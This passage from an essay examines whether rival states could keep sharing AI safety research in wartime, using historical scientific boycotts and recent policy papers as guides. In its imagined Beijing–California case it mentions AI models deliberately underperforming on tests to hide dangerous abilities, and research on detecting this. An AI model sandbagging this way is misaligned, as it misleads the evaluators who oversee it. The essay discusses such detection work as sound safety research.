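Safety research is a poor field in which to rely on this. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that any unchallenged safety claim is a possible single point of failure, and that results should stay provisional until other teams have tried hard to break them. Domestic critics could do some of this testing, but foreign ones would add people with different employers, models and assumptions. An enemy would be the most motivated critic, but in a war would keep any flaws secret and exploit them. The value of foreign criticism therefore depends on relations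 being good enough for people to publish what they find.

### One discovery under three sets of conditions

Suppose a university team in Beijing finds a way to tell whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test to hide a dangerous ability, and a team in California that tests American models wants to use the method. For that to happen, the Beijing team must be free to publish it, the paper must reach California, the team there must take it seriously enough to try it, and the two teams must be able to discuss any problems. The outcomes in this imaginary case are inferences from the historical record.

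Under the conditions of 1917, the method would probably never leave Beijing. An army could use a test of what a model can really do to find out which models were good at attacking enemy networks, so the government would keep the test secret, as governments did with weather reports in the First World War. China's allies might get it through military attachés. If the censors thought it harmless, the journal would reach California well over a year late. The method could arrive sooner through a scientist in a neutral country who understood it and knew someone in California willing to listen, as de Sitter knew Eddington.

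If China had lost the war and the conditions of 1921 applied, the team could publish freely, and the journal would reach California after about three months. But more than half of international congresses would be closed to the team, and the union for its field could not admit it. Few Californians would read the paper. Those who did might write to ask for the test questions, but Beijing's academy would advise the team to send nothing until the Americans treated it as an equal, as the German academies advised their scholars in October 1919. The method would have the best chance of reaching the Americans through a young researcher from Beijing who spent a winter at a neutral institute, as Heisenberg did in Copenhagen.

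In a war today, a few hours could determine whether the team's work got abroad. If the team posted its paper and code before an official intervened, people in California could download them at once, and no government could recall them. If an official had to approve the paper first, it would stop in Beijing, as in 1917.

The Californians would have good reason to distrust code from an enemy state. But they could write their own version from the paper and try it on a small model they had deliberately trained to hide an ability. If the method found the ability, it would not matter who had invented it. Astronomers could check the comet telegrams of the First World War just as easily.

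The exchange would probably break down at the discussion stage. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) notes that the US Treasury clarified in 2004 that Americans may review and copy-edit papers by authors under sanctions, but that substantially rewriting or co-authoring one could count as a forbidden service. Wartime rules are unlikely to be looser. If the method failed on a large American model, the Californians might have no lawful way to explain why, and their employer would not want an enemy to know. The Beijing team would keep trusting a faulty test, much as De Donder's mistake went uncorrected in occupied Brussels.

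The outcome would be worse if a company in California had made the discovery. The company could keep the method secret without a censor's intervention, and fast delivery helps only with results that are released.

### Which topics rivals could safely share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks at what a state could lose by working with a rival on safety. Joint research might make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm. The paper then examines four areas of research.

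| Area | Could it make AI more powerful? | Could it expose secrets? | Could a partner do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about a system, such as how much computing power its training used | Mostly not | Yes, if it needs details of chips or data centres | It could build in a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols: written procedures and standards | Hardly | Only on sensitive topics, which partners can avoid | Not directly, but states can bend standards to suit themselves |
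| Infrastructure: shared software and computers | Slightly, since most tools have many uses | Yes, if it builds on national systems | Yes, by tampering or by misusing the computers |
| Evaluations: tests of what a model can do | Yes, if testers share ways to draw out its best performance | Yes, on subjects such as hacking | Little with shared test questions, more with joint tests of real models |

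They concluded that verification and protocols were easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, but they didn't rule out sharing the latter two. Their example of the problem with evaluations is the instruction "think step by step". Testers use it to see the best a model can do, but it also improves the model's performance on many tasks, and some developers have built it into their products. The Beijing team's method would also fall into this harder category.

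Writers in 2026 were more willing to share tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a meeting in May, and its contributors included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. It describes "areas of mutual interest" in which developers lose little by collaborating, and cites Bucknall and colleagues for a list that includes risk evaluations, though their paper is less optimistic. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* goes further by proposing joint red teaming, in which testers from different countries attack a model together to find its weaknesses. Bucknall and colleagues had worried about this kind of access.

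MacCarthy and Schonander would also make test methods a central subject of exchange, including those for hacking and for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans should want even an adversary to have it. If the details are too risky to share, the two sides can discuss their general approach to testing instead. Sheehan's rule is sensible, but nobody can measure those percentages reliably in advance, and in a war officials would probably assume the worst.

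RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues for keeping technical work out of exchanges with China. Developers can use the same method, training on human ratings, to make a model respect freedom or repeat Communist Party ideology. A test of a model's hacking ability can become training material for hacking tools. Research into the inner workings of models has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips. Even a pure gain in safety could backfire, because an army is more likely to use a system it can control. RAND therefore prefers subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, where China has practical experience.

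Other researchers have similar worries that have little to do with China. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some techniques for making models do what their developers want also plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. It recommends that technical papers include a short assessment of this risk. *Position* (2026) discusses the use of such techniques for censorship but opposes halting the research, because badly behaved models also harm people.

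The strongest objection to restriction is that the other side will make the same discoveries anyway. RAND replies that even a few months' lead could matter. This argument depends on the United States being ahead. In January 2025, RAND considered that quite clear for technical safety research. Sheehan thinks the lead is far from guaranteed and that the next breakthrough in testing may well come from China. If he is right, restriction would also keep useful work away from Americans.

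These proposals are for rivals at peace. In a war, each government would decide system by system whether it wanted the enemy's AI to be more reliable. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation with the Soviet Union, because an accidental launch would have endangered both. It later withheld such help from Pakistan, fearing that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. By the same reasoning, a government might tell an enemy how to stop an AI system from launching an attack by mistake, but not how to make its drones follow orders.

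War would probably also change the order that Bucknall and colleagues suggested. Verification looks fairly safe in peacetime, but much of it concerns chips and data centres, which would be military targets. Written protocols would be less affected, since anyone can publish them without revealing how a particular system works.

### What research communities could do beforehand

Researchers cannot overrule a government at war, but they can choose how to organise their field before a war starts. Nobody has tried the following measures in a war between AI powers, so we can again only infer their likely effects from the historical record.

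The precedent best supports routine exchange, because the comet telegrams and latitude readings outlasted most other ties after 1914. AI safety researchers could start something similar by regularly publishing test results on open-weight models in an agreed format, so that groups in either country could rerun the tests. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested a similar approach to AI incidents, in which each side first shares limited information, some of it already public, and adds more later.

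In the First World War, governments stopped sharing weather reports as soon as gunners needed them, and they would stop sharing AI safety results about hacking just as fast. Researchers could still exchange results about false or biased answers, which Bucknall and colleagues consider less sensitive. Unfortunately, the exchanges most likely to survive a war would deal with the less dangerous risks.

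A neutral host can keep such a service going if it has people who understand the work, as Copenhagen did for the astronomers' telegrams. Singapore has such people at its AI Verify Foundation, which developed Project Moonshot, a testing tool that the network of government AI institutes used in a joint trial. But American warships use a naval base in Singapore, and either side could put pressure on its government, so a second host elsewhere would be prudent. The hosts should also agree on the handover in peacetime, because the academies failed when they tried to arrange theirs after the war had started.

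Personal contacts also take time to build. RAND finds that earlier meetings between experts helped Americans and Soviets cooperate on nuclear locks, and that the lack of such meetings hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. Some such contacts exist in AI. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai in March 2026 to compare how their countries regulate the most advanced AI.

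Rules against excluding people by nationality are worth having. They helped keep Russian physicists in their international union after 2022, though they did not bind laboratories or governments. A conference that must obey American sanctions could promise to exclude only people the law requires it to exclude, and name the sanctions list it uses. It could also let people take part as individuals, as the physics union did. These measures would not help a researcher whose own government or employer told them to stay home.

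Expiry dates can end an exclusion sooner, though they cannot make the excluded side come back. They address a different fault in the rules of 1919, which kept the exclusion in force until two-thirds of the members voted to end it. If it had instead lapsed at each general assembly unless a majority renewed it, the Allied majority would probably have renewed it in July 1922. It would have ended in July 1925, when most of those present wanted to lift it, eleven months before the actual repeal. If renewal had needed two-thirds, it might have ended in 1922. The German academies would probably have stayed away in either case, because they had begun their counter-boycott in 1919.

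Restraint in collective statements takes little effort, and it would have prevented some of the bitterness of 1914. Lorentz complained that the 93 had vouched for things they could not have known. A professional society could speak only about matters it has checked and leave other statements to individual members, as Waldeyer and Diels told Haeckel to do that August.

Silence also does harm, because members in a country under attack may reasonably see it as indifference, as many Ukrainians have since 2022. A scientific society could condemn an invasion without blaming every scientist in the invading country. It could also put off decisions about membership until the war is over, as Planck persuaded the Berlin academy to do.
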